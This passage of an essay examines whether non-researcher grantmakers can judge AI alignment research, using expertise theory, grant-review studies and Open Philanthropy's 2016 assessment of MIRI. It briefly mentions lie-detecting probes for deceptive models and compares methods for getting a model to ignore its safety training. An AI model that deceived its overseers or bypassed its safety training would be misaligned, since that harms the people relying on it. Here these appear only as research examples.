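Collins and Evans also suggest that a practice language would decay or become distorted in someone who lost touch with practitioners. If they are right, a strategist who depends on researchers for arguments would run out of new ones when the researchers stopped, whereas a practitioner could carry on alone for some time. They add that a clear explanation of a science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they don't. The risk may be greater with conceptual essays, which often contain no equations or code that readers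 would notice they couldn't follow.

Still, some strategists do seem to contribute, because some conceptual researchers in alignment are qualified only by a record of good arguments. That record seems the right test. A person contributes to an agenda, whatever their job title, if they have repeatedly come up with arguments that were new to its researchers and that the researchers then used. A strategist who explains and compares existing positions well is an interactional expert. One useful suggestion, a case that Goddiksen raised, is not enough to settle the question, because expertise is an ability and anyone can be lucky once. Passing the test for a conceptual agenda would not show whether the person can judge an experiment.

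### Political and technical parts of a grant decision

Collins, Evans and Weinel divide public decisions about technology into a political phase, which concerns preferences and priorities, and a technical phase, which concerns knowledge of the world. They list funders and philanthropists in the political phase, as people whose resources may change the direction of research. People don't need technical expertise to take part in that phase, but they need relevant expertise or experience to have standing in the technical phase. The two phases can happen at the same time.

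A decision about an alignment grant usually involves both questions of priorities and technical questions. Funders set priorities when they decide how much to spend on alignment rather than biosecurity, or how to weigh a modest chance of a large benefit. Whether a proposed method could detect a deceptive model is a technical question. A funder who tells an applicant that an agenda is "not promising" may mean that the research won't mature in time to matter, that the method won't work, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. The applicant needs to know which, since a researcher might well know more than the funder about the method and less about the alternatives.

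Collins, Evans and Weinel can imagine special interactional experts contributing credibly to a committee that discusses the future of a specialty. But they add that in many circumstances these experts should not exercise the power that goes with the responsibilities of professional scientists. In AI safety, some special interactional experts already exercise that power by recommending or approving grants.

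### Six roles

The same job title can cover people with very different knowledge, so these are typical positions only:

| Role | Standing in alignment research | Contributory expertise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist grantmaker hired from university | A newcomer, later fluent in a few areas | Grantmaking, with experience |
| Grantmaker who was a technical researcher | Contributory in one or two practices, fluent in some others | Grantmaking, with experience |
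| Researcher who makes grants part-time | Contributory and up to date in a narrow area | Varies |
| Policy adviser | Often a reader or occasional listener | Law, government or negotiation |
| Generalist strategist | Fluent in several agendas, perhaps contributory in a conceptual one | Forecasting or setting priorities |
| Former researcher | Contributory in a practice as it used to be | Often management or communication |

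**Generalist grantmakers.** In the comments on his recruiting post, Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired straight from university or around the time of graduate school. He said that all of them directed a great deal of money and helped shape the team's strategy within 18 months. One was Hazell, who worked on governance and policy, so this record is weak evidence about grants for technical research. Hazell has written that the job suits people who prefer breadth to depth. A grantmaker may know one or two areas well, but most have a broad remit and have to defer to others fairly often.

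Coefficient's hiring criteria fit that description. An applicant for its 2026 generalist jobs, which also covered other catastrophic risks, shared the rejection email under Muehlhauser's post. Coefficient had received more than 1,500 applications. It said the strongest candidates had real prior exposure to the field, proposed good projects, and reasoned clearly about uncertainty and trade-offs, and it did not mention having done research.

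By Collins and Evans's standards, most new graduates begin with neither kind of expertise in alignment, only what they have read. Grantmaking gives them unusually good access to researchers. But a grantmaker with a broad remit has to divide their time among many communities, while a fieldworker who becomes fluent in a year or two has spent that time with one.

**Grantmakers who were researchers.** Jake Mendel studied physics and mathematics at Cambridge. According to Open Philanthropy, he was an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, before joining the funder in November 2024. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), he writes that he spends a decent part of his time on technical questions, mostly by talking to leading researchers, but has less time for the low-level details. On large grants with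 technical and non-technical sides, he often works with a generalist who checks, for example, whether the organisation has a healthy board.

A colleague wrote in the comments that Mendel, who knew interpretability and theory far better than the colleague did, could attract better proposals in those areas, assess them faster and defend them more comfortably inside the organisation. As a result, the colleague said, the funder made more grants in those areas, and more varied ones. This is one colleague's impression, given under a post meant to attract applicants, but it plausibly explains how contributory expertise affects grantmaking.

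The advantage is narrow. Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro wrote Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which covers 21 research areas. Three people cannot have worked in all of them, so for most they must have relied on fluency, reading and other people's advice.

**Researchers who make grants part-time** keep doing research, and their knowledge stays current. Manifund gives some of them budgets for regranting. Richardson writes in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that this is partly to make use of their particular expertise. One such grant was the first funding for Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. These researchers are still outsiders to most other agendas, and they may know the applicants in their own area too well to judge them impartially.

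A policy adviser who can draft a workable law has contributory expertise in policy, which few alignment researchers share. On technical matters, the Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests that non-experts could use their social knowledge of experts more systematically, and so become active rather than passive consumers of technical advice. It also considers the role of intermediaries between experts and non-experts.

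Collins, Evans and Weinel would limit the adviser's role more precisely. They argue that political actors should define the problem and technical experts should then decide which kinds of expertise are relevant to it. Their example of getting this wrong is the response to Chernobyl fallout on British sheep farms. Scientists treated it as a question about isotopes and soil, so they left out the farmers, who knew how sheep graze. A public programme that lists its eligible topics in advance makes a similar choice about whose knowledge counts. If its staff write that list without asking theorists, they may exclude theory without deciding that it is useless.

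**Generalist strategists.** Ajeya Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. Redwood Research's biography of Cotra lists a degree in electrical engineering and computer science, followed by work on when transformative AI might arrive, the returns to funding different causes, and how to divide a budget among different worldviews. This is contributory expertise in forecasting and setting priorities. It helps in deciding how much alignment research to fund and how soon, but forecasting and setting priorities are different practices from the research the grants supported.

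*What's wrong with grantmaking?*, an essay that promotes the work of Atlas Computing, proposes that large funders hire full-time "field strategists" to work out what success in AI safety would require and which projects it depends on. Its author talked to grantmakers at major funders and found no explicit written strategy of this kind that they used to assess proposals. A field strategist would need to be fluent in many research agendas, so it would matter a good deal which researchers they talked to.

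Someone who left research five years ago can still recognise a badly designed experiment, but may not know which methods people have since abandoned. Conversation can keep them fluent in the field's language even as their practical skills become outdated. Mendel has been away from full-time research for two years and now works on what Coefficient Giving calls "short timelines special projects". He does not expect to publish any papers in the foreseeable future.

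Grantmaking also has its own skills, such as judging people and seeing what a small project could become. Mendel's best example began when the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that develops ways to prove that software does what it should, and they say they would probably have been less ambitious without the grant. They did the research, but Mendel helped widen its scope, which someone delivering the heating fuel would not do.

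### The dispute over funders' technical depth

Some alignment researchers believe that the largest funder, Coefficient, has too few people who can assess conceptual and theoretical work on its merits. One of them made this complaint in a comment on Mendel's post, after three calls with Coefficient's staff. The critic thought Coefficient could fund such work but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hard parts of alignment, though some, including Mendel, had a fair amount.

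The critic blamed the conversations that grantmakers have. Most people who talk to them want money for something specific, so the grantmakers find it hard to learn from them. Most people who do understand the hard problems are not very good at passing an ideological Turing test on experimental research. As in the imitation game, passing means stating an opposing view so well that its supporters can't tell you from one of their own. Grantmakers who favour experiments therefore probably come away frustrated and give the theorists' views too little weight.

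Coefficient's staff accept part of this. Mendel wrote that if readers wish the team were funding something, there is a good chance the team has too little time to think about the area or lacks "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". While setting up a new technical team, Favaloro replied to an earlier critic and agreed that difficulty hiring technical grantmakers had held grants back. But he added that when the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

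Favaloro's observation is hard to interpret because a team without expertise in an area might also fail to recognise an excellent project there. The critic's position has a similar weakness. One of the main disagreements in alignment is whether conceptual work is the most important kind, and a grantmaker who understood the case for it and rejected it would make the same grants as one who had never understood it. The ideological Turing test could help tell them apart. If conceptual researchers judged that a grantmaker stated their case as well as they do themselves, they would have to treat a refusal to fund their work as a disagreement. If they didn't, Coefficient would have a better reason to hire someone who knows the area.

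Hiring technical grantmakers has been difficult. When Mendel got his job, he was the only candidate left. A year later, in November 2025, the technical team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million of grants. The team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them prefer to stay in research. The critic thought that one grantmaker who deeply understood the hard problems would roughly double the amount of well-directed money, and sent Coefficient about ten names. Many of those ten also did not want to leave their research or other work, but were interested in making grants alongside it.

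## Can a fluent outsider judge an agenda?

A funder who calls an agenda strong may mean that its results are right, that they were hard to get, that more work would produce good results, or that success would make AI safer. These judgements need different knowledge, and an outsider is better placed to make some of them than others, but people often give a single verdict on all of them.

### Four separate judgements

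Suppose a team has trained a probe that seems to detect when a model is lying, and wants money to develop it.

The funder may first ask whether the result is correct. Noticing that the probe has learned an irrelevant cue, such as sentence length, usually takes contributory expertise and time to examine the data and code. Checking a proof takes a mathematician, or a computer if somebody has written out the steps formally, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the researchers say it means. Correctness is still the easiest judgement to delegate, because competent checkers normally end up agreeing.

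The difficulty of getting the result matters mainly as evidence about the team. If any competent engineer could have trained the probe in a week, the probe is weak evidence that the team can solve the harder problems in its proposal. People who have tried similar things know where the difficulties are, whereas the reader of a finished paper sees only the approach that worked. A fluent outsider can learn which well-known problems are considered hard. But researchers in a new agenda often pose their own problems, which have no reputation yet. Open Philanthropy faced the same difficulty when it assessed MIRI's papers in 2016. Judgments of difficulty also go out of date quickly now that coding agents do so much of the routine work.

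Judging whether an agenda is promising means forecasting what a few more years of work on it would produce, compared with what the same money would produce elsewhere. Practitioners know the obstacles best, but a fluent outsider with a broad remit may know more about the competing approaches and how often similar agendas have succeeded.

Finally, the funder has to judge whether success would matter for safety. A working lie detector would help only if it still worked on more capable models, if AI companies used it, and if it was ready before the models it was meant for. Interpretability researchers are the people to ask about the first condition. But even five years of work on probes gives them no special authority on the other two, which require forecasting and knowledge of the companies, or on how much to care about one kind of disaster rather than another, which is a question of values.

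An agenda can do well on one of these judgements and badly on another. A theorem may be correct and very hard to prove, yet have no bearing on any system anyone will build, while a simple experiment may matter a great deal. A funder who rightly trusts a specialist about correctness can easily start trusting them about importance too.

### The case for the outsider

The argument that a fluent outsider can judge research has three premises. The first is that judging research requires understanding it but not being able to do it. The second is that long conversation with practitioners can provide that understanding. The third is that peer review already relies on this kind of understanding.

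The first premise is least convincing for judgements of correctness. Checking a proof is much the same activity as writing one, and a reader who can't follow the steps has to trust the mathematician. Checking an experiment can mean rerunning part of it. The premise is more plausible for judgements of promise and importance, which people make largely by comparing what different researchers have told them.

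The second premise, which Collins and colleagues still held in 2024, depends on what counts as understanding. An imitation game tests understanding through conversation, and someone else chooses the questions. A person reading a proposal has to notice without prompting that a control is missing or that the argument relies too heavily on an assumption, which may well be harder than answering a question well.

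The third premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. Reviewers who haven't done the exact work under review have normally done something like it. An interpretability researcher who reviews a paper on an unfamiliar method has seen plenty of experiments fail, including some whose first results looked excellent. Peer review is therefore good evidence that researchers can judge work close to their own, but poor evidence about people who have never done research. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins and colleagues say that people with only interactional expertise rarely contribute to technical decisions in practice, because accountability matters so much.

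So the argument works best for an outsider who judges promise and importance and gets somebody else to check the results.

### Collins and Barish on detector noise

Collins's argument with Barry Barish, LIGO's director, shows how far fluency can take someone on a purely technical question. Each of LIGO's detectors splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two long arms at right angles. Mirrors at the far ends reflect the halves back, and they recombine. A passing gravitational wave slightly lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the light recombines. Anything else that moves the mirrors or disturbs the light is noise, and too much of it would hide the wave.

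Barish was counting on the extra length of the new detectors. A wave changes the length of an arm by a fixed proportion, so the change is a hundred times bigger in a 4-kilometre arm than in the prototype's 40-metre one. If the noise stays the same, the signal is a hundred times stronger relative to it. The prototype could already detect movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, and Barish thought its results ruled out a large unknown source of noise.

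Collins's question about power recycling revealed a gap in this. Laser light arrives as individual photons at slightly irregular intervals. This irregularity, called shot noise, matters less when there is more light. The full-size detectors needed power recycling to get enough light, so they would differ from the prototype in more than length.

Barish answered by distinguishing fundamental noise, which could limit the detector's performance, from technical noise, which came from how well the engineers handled the light. He expected only technical noise from the new arrangement. Collins replied that LIGO's previous director, Robbie Vogt, had said unexpected noise appeared whenever the team changed the configuration. Barish classed that noise as technical too.

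By this point they were disagreeing about whether engineers could remove noise that nobody had yet seen. Collins had reached that question through conversation, but conversation gave him no way to answer it. Barish was relying on an experienced experimenter's sense of what hard work can fix. LIGO's later success suggests that Barish was right, though a single success can't show whose reasoning was better.

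Collins was drawing on Vogt and on the dissenting scientist Bob Spero, so two groups of physicists were in a sense arguing through him. A fluent funder can do something similar by taking a dissenter's objection to the head of a project, following the reply, and noticing which part of the objection it leaves unanswered.

Collins claimed no say in the decision, for reasons that concern his position more than his knowledge. In a passage from his 2004 book, which Collins and Evans reprint, he grants for the sake of argument that he did quite well, but writes that "nothing turns on what I think". Barish had to act on his own judgement and take responsibility for it. The physicists had already discounted the uncertainties, even if they had never spelled them out, and they accepted that they might be wrong. Collins held that decisions in such a specialised science should stay with the core set.

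A grantmaker's position is different because a great deal depends on what the grantmaker thinks. Grantmakers are accountable for the money, so by the argument from responsibility they should decide whether to fund a project, while researchers should decide whether its method can work. But in practice, a funder who rejects a project because they think its method can't work has decided both questions.

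Leaving the technical question to the core set is also riskier in a small field. LIGO had a dissenter in Spero, who thought his own director was wrong. An alignment agenda may have five researchers who all believe in it and need it to continue, which leaves an outsider no dissenter to learn from.

Collins suggested one possible exception. He imagined that gravitational waves could cause cancer in people who lived near power lines. The physicists had dismissed some reported detections of strong waves, which was reasonable while only physics was at stake. If lives depended on the answer, a fluent outsider might have good reason to press them about the doubts they had set aside. Collins and Evans say that the physicists still shouldn't change their minds about the detections, but might describe the remaining uncertainty differently to whoever has to decide on precautions.

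Alignment is closer to this imaginary case than to LIGO because a failure could harm people who have no part in the research. Outsiders therefore have a good claim to help decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, but a much weaker claim to judge how much there is.

### Reviewers close to the subject

No experiment seems to have compared fluent outsiders with practitioners on real grant decisions. The nearest evidence compares researchers who work close to a proposal's subject with those who work further from it.

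Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease, and 142 of the school's researchers evaluated them. Roughly a third of the evaluators had published on the disease, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection with it. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

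Boudreau and colleagues measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. That is a large effect, because the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.7 points after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Specialists probably give lower scores because they notice more faults.

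The choice of evaluator also changed which proposals ranked highest. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores, instead of the average across all assigned evaluators, moved a typical proposal 32 places. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average. Some of the 32-place movement is due to chance, because the closest evaluators' ranking uses fewer scores.

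Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, those with the most pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The evaluators may have been prejudiced against unfamiliar ideas, but Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

Nobody knows which of the 150 proposals were good, so the experiment can't show who judged best. There are indirect signs that the specialists were better at telling the strongest proposals apart. But the evaluators had published 101 papers on average, and even the most distant were accomplished medical researchers. They were much closer to the proposals than a grantmaker hired straight from university is to a paper on interpretability.

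The safest lesson for alignment funders is not to compare specialists' scores directly with generalists'. If interpretability researchers review one project and generalists review another, the second project has an advantage unrelated to its merit. An agenda that resembles nothing else in the field may also get low scores from both groups.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) compared the decisions of committees that assess grants for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with what happened afterwards. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good applicants attract more citations, so simply counting close reviewers would have mixed up closeness with quality. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones, so Li instead compared applicants in the same meeting who had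 the same total number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them.

She measured quality by the publications and citations that the proposed research eventually produced. She could include rejected applications because applicants had often nearly finished the work and published it anyway.

An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covers almost 100,000 applications. Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Committees were also better at identifying good work by applicants close to a permanent member, and the correlation Li used to measure this was over 50 percent higher for those applicants. The published version concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. According to the American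 Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

A loss of 3% is small, but the alternative to a close reviewer at the NIH is another active scientist in a related field. Replacing close reviewers with people who had never done research would probably cause a larger loss, though Li's data can't show how much larger.

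Reviewers whose own work was close to a proposal were harsher in Boudreau's experiment and more favorable in Li's study. Anonymity may explain part of the difference, since the NIH reviewers in Li's study knew who had applied and discussed the applications together. Alignment grantmakers usually know the applicants too, so the NIH is the better comparison in this respect.

Citations are a bigger problem because they reflect what other researchers found useful, and a small agenda will collect few however good it is. Alignment research is meant to prevent failures in systems that may not exist yet. If those systems turn out to be safe, it will be hard to say which research deserves the credit, and if an agenda ends early, we may never learn whether it would have worked.

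### Ideas that look good on paper

A proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts' opinions of research ideas hold up once the ideas have been carried out. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, who each spent about 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had produced the other 24.

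Experts had already rated the ideas on paper. Another 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing whether each idea had come from a person or a machine. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
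| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts rated the AI ideas clearly higher on paper, but that lead disappeared when people tried them. The AI ideas' final scores were lower than those of the human ideas, though with so few projects this could be chance. Current models may well produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But the raters were human experts, and they overrated a whole group of ideas that read well because they overlooked weaknesses that became clear in the finished projects.

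The scores for individual ideas are more discouraging for funders. Si and colleagues found that, in most cases, an idea's rating on paper correlated only weakly with its rating after the project was carried out. Among the AI-generated ideas, those rated most exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting than the rest afterward. Six of the 43 projects concerned safety, too few to analyse separately.

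In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked a question with a definite answer, unlike reviewers' scores, which are partly a matter of taste. They showed 25 NLP researchers two methods for the same task, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. The researchers worked in groups of five, each on a topic its members knew, and one of the topics was alignment.

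The groups' majority views were right for 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Counting only the best person on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised this to 60%. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons and let it search the literature, and it got 64.4%. The pairs were few and deliberately difficult, so researchers may do better than chance in general. They often chose the more mathematically complex method when it was the less effective one. A funder could make the same mistake when judging a theoretical agenda.

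These results narrow the gap between practitioners and outsiders in judging promise, mainly because the practitioners did so badly. They don't show that an outsider would have done better. An agenda is also much larger than a single method. Its researchers can drop methods that fail and try others, so its prospects depend partly on how well they adapt. Neither study tested whether anyone can predict that.

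Forecasting models may eventually help, but they need to learn from a record of which ideas won. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards to train small models to make such forecasts. Researchers who study attacks on AI models have similar test scores, but agent foundations has no leaderboard, so it is hard to tell when a person's or a model's judgements about it have been poor.

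### What better judgement is worth

An invented example shows how much a better judge could improve a funder's choices. Suppose that 10 of 100 agendas are good. A fluent outsider approves 60% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, while a specialist approves 80% and 20%. If *p* is the share of agendas that are good, and a judge approves a share *a* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones, then the share of approved agendas that are good is

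*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The outsider approves 6 good agendas and 27 bad ones, so about 18% of the approved agendas are good. The specialist approves 8 good ones and 18 bad ones, or about 31% good. Both do better than the 10% the funder would get by choosing at random, and the specialist does much better than the outsider. Even so, more than two-thirds of the specialist's choices are bad, because the original pool had nine bad agendas for every good one.

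Now suppose that all 100 agendas are in the specialist's own field, and that loyalty leads the specialist to let through some that they would otherwise have rejected:

| Judge | Good agendas approved (of 10) | Bad agendas approved (of 90) | Share of approvals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 6 | 27 | 18% |
| Impartial specialist | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Specialist who lets through a quarter of the rejects | 8.5 | 36 | 19% |
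| Specialist who lets through half of the rejects | 9 | 54 | 14% |

If favouritism leads the specialist to approve a quarter of the agendas they would otherwise reject, they lose nearly all of their advantage over the outsider. If they approve half, their choices are worse than the outsider's. This happens because most of the agendas they would otherwise reject are bad.

The bias Li measured was much smaller than this. But an NIH committee has dozens of members, who can outvote a colleague with a favourite subject. A researcher who makes grants alone, or a grantmaker who needs one other person's approval, is less constrained.

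How much favouritism matters also depends on whether the funder is short of money or good applications. The specialist who lets through a quarter of the rejects still misses fewer good agendas than the outsider, 1.5 against 4. A funder with little money should care most about the share of its approvals that are good. A funder with more money than good applications, as Coefficient says is the case in many of the areas it wants to fund, might reasonably accept more failures to miss fewer good agendas.

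Nobody knows the real percentages for any alignment grantmaker, because nobody has a list of which agendas were good. Grantmakers could still test part of their judgement by recording predictions they can check within a year, such as whether a result will replicate, whether a team will reach its next milestone, or whether another group will take up the method. A good record would be evidence that they can judge correctness and short-term promise, but little evidence that they can judge what matters for safety.

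A funder could also require both judges to approve. If the outsider and the impartial specialist made their mistakes independently, they would both approve 4.8 good agendas and 5.4 bad ones on average, so 47% of the funded agendas would be good. But more than half of the good agendas would be rejected. Requiring both approvals would help less if the outsider had learned about the agenda mainly from that specialist, because the two would then tend to make the same mistakes. Collins could challenge Barish because Collins himself had also been talking to Spero.

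## Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked machine learning researchers, outside academics and its own staff to judge agent foundations, the alignment agenda of MIRI, which had applied for funding. It then published much of what they wrote. Few funding decisions in alignment have left such a full record, so we can see from it what each kind of expertise added.

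### What agent foundations sought

MIRI's researchers thought nobody could say, even in theory, what it would mean for a machine to reason well. The ideal reasoner in textbooks has unlimited computing power and is separate from the world it reasons about. A real AI system is part of the world and can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. It may also have to predict copies of itself or design a more capable successor. MIRI wanted a mathematical account of good reasoning and good decisions that covered these cases.

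This was basic research, and MIRI did not expect anyone to run the resulting formulas on a real computer. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explains in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) that he and his colleagues imagined designing a safe system with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles that would remain even with that much computing power.

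Most of the work that Open Philanthropy reviewed concerned logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Nobody knows this digit, so a sensible guess gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Standard probability theory forbids this because the definition of π already settles the digit, so the probability that it is 7 must be either 0 or 1. More generally, any statement that follows from the axioms must have a probability of 1, however long its proof is, so a reasoner who obeyed all the rules would already have to know every theorem.

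MIRI had two partial solutions, both by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues. "Inductive Coherence" describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Its probabilities respect logical relations, so once it has determined that two statements are incompatible, their probabilities add up to at most 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about patterns. For example, a program given many digits of π should assign equal probabilities to a 3 and a 5 in some distant position, even without a proof that all digits are equally common. MIRI was surprised that the simplest method for each goal was incompatible with the simplest method for the other.

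Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others at MIRI announced in September 2016, achieves both goals. It works like a betting market in mathematical statements. Each contract pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The prices must not let any trader with a reasonably fast strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the market kept overpricing the digit 7, a trader could keep betting against it, so the prices have to come to reflect the pattern. If contracts on two incompatible statements kept costing more than $1 together, a trader could keep selling both. MIRI's algorithm finds suitable prices, though far too slowly for practical use.

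### How the funder divided the work

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months. They were the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues, an unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", a paper on proof-checking software, and the still unpublished result on logical induction. Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, led the investigation.

Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who now runs Anthropic, took part as technical advisers. MIRI (2016) pointed out that all four had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a different agenda from MIRI's, based on machine learning. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student.

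Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter for safety, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. Dewey, Beckstead, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Beckstead asked the academic reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. He asked the other reviewers, the advisers, how much progress the results made on MIRI's own agenda, and how much the risk from AI would fall with more work of the same kind. This division was sensible because a professor can find a mistake in a proof without ever having thought about AI risk.

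The choice of papers was less fortunate. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them. MIRI regarded the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues as a single result, interesting because the papers conflicted, but different outsiders reviewed each one. No outsiders reviewed logical induction, the result MIRI considered most important, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential; only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

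### What the reviewers found

The paper on proof-checking software, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, got the best review. An AI system that rewrites itself would need to check that its next version is safe, and that version would need to check the one after it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that no sufficiently powerful and consistent logic can prove its own consistency, which seems to rule out such a chain of checks. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of levels, in which a program can trust a fixed number of generations of successors and each successor can trust one fewer.

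The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. The reviewer also noticed that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built a working checker for the proofs inside their system, an omission that non-experts might easily miss. Soares agreed with this assessment.

Both advisers who reviewed the same paper wrote that they weren't well qualified to judge its technical quality, but they questioned its importance. They didn't expect real AI systems to rely on proofs, so they doubted that those systems would run into the problem. The most impressive paper therefore did little to persuade the funder that the agenda would make AI safer.

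"Asymptotic Convergence" did worse. An expert in online learning, the study of programs that make a series of predictions and learn from the outcomes, found several gaps in its main proof. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He later conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

The two outside reviewers of that paper disagreed about its difficulty. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. One reviewer suggested a standard method that should handle the problem more simply, and Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. The other reviewer doubted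 the argument in that part of the paper. So neighbouring experts can disagree even about technical points in their own field.

One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", who was working on how to make decisions with limited computing power, found the general subject very interesting but the paper's definition not very useful. The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, meaning it grows like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, and someone who stopped it early couldn't tell how close its answer was to the final one. Soares answered that existing ideal reasoners can't run on any computer at all, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress. Both points seem correct, since the reviewer wanted a theory of real decision-makers with limited resources and MIRI wanted a better theory of ideal reasoning.

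### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might support. Reviewers had generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the proof-checking paper. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

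Open Philanthropy compared the total MIRI output under review with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers considered "unsupervised" important because they expected a supervised student to do much more. One critic thought the comparison unfair, and would have been delighted if a bright student with no supervisor had produced something like MIRI's work on AI safety. The critic cared more about the theory MIRI was building than about the theorems it had proved. One of the reviewers replied that several reviews had also considered the theory and asked whether its definitions made sense.

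Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It said that a case could be made for anything from nothing to the full $1.5 million a year. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem years before most people took it seriously, it thought differently from other groups, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy gave money mostly for these reasons, rather than because of the papers. It also doubted its own judgement, since so few people were clearly qualified to assess the work.

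Those doubts were partly due to Christiano. He had thought about such problems for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how MIRI's research could help. But he had also written papers with MIRI's researchers, and people who spend years on a subject are usually those who thought it promising from the start. He was also optimistic only relative to the other advisers, and one adviser's review cites his argument that the problem behind the proof-checking paper was probably not a serious obstacle.

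### Forecasting an unimpressed reviewer

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI what it expected them to say. MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares also gave percentages, with the warning that he hadn't thought about them very hard:

| Paper | Forecast for an outside review: good / middling / bad | What the outside reviewers thought |
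|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither was much impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% / 57% / 35% | Neither thought it important |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| Proof-checking paper | 10% / 65% / 25% | Impressive, an important milestone |

MIRI said afterwards that the reviews mostly matched its predictions. Soares was right about the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues but wrong about the proof-checking paper, the only one that an outsider clearly admired. He had given only a 10% chance to the kind of praise it received.

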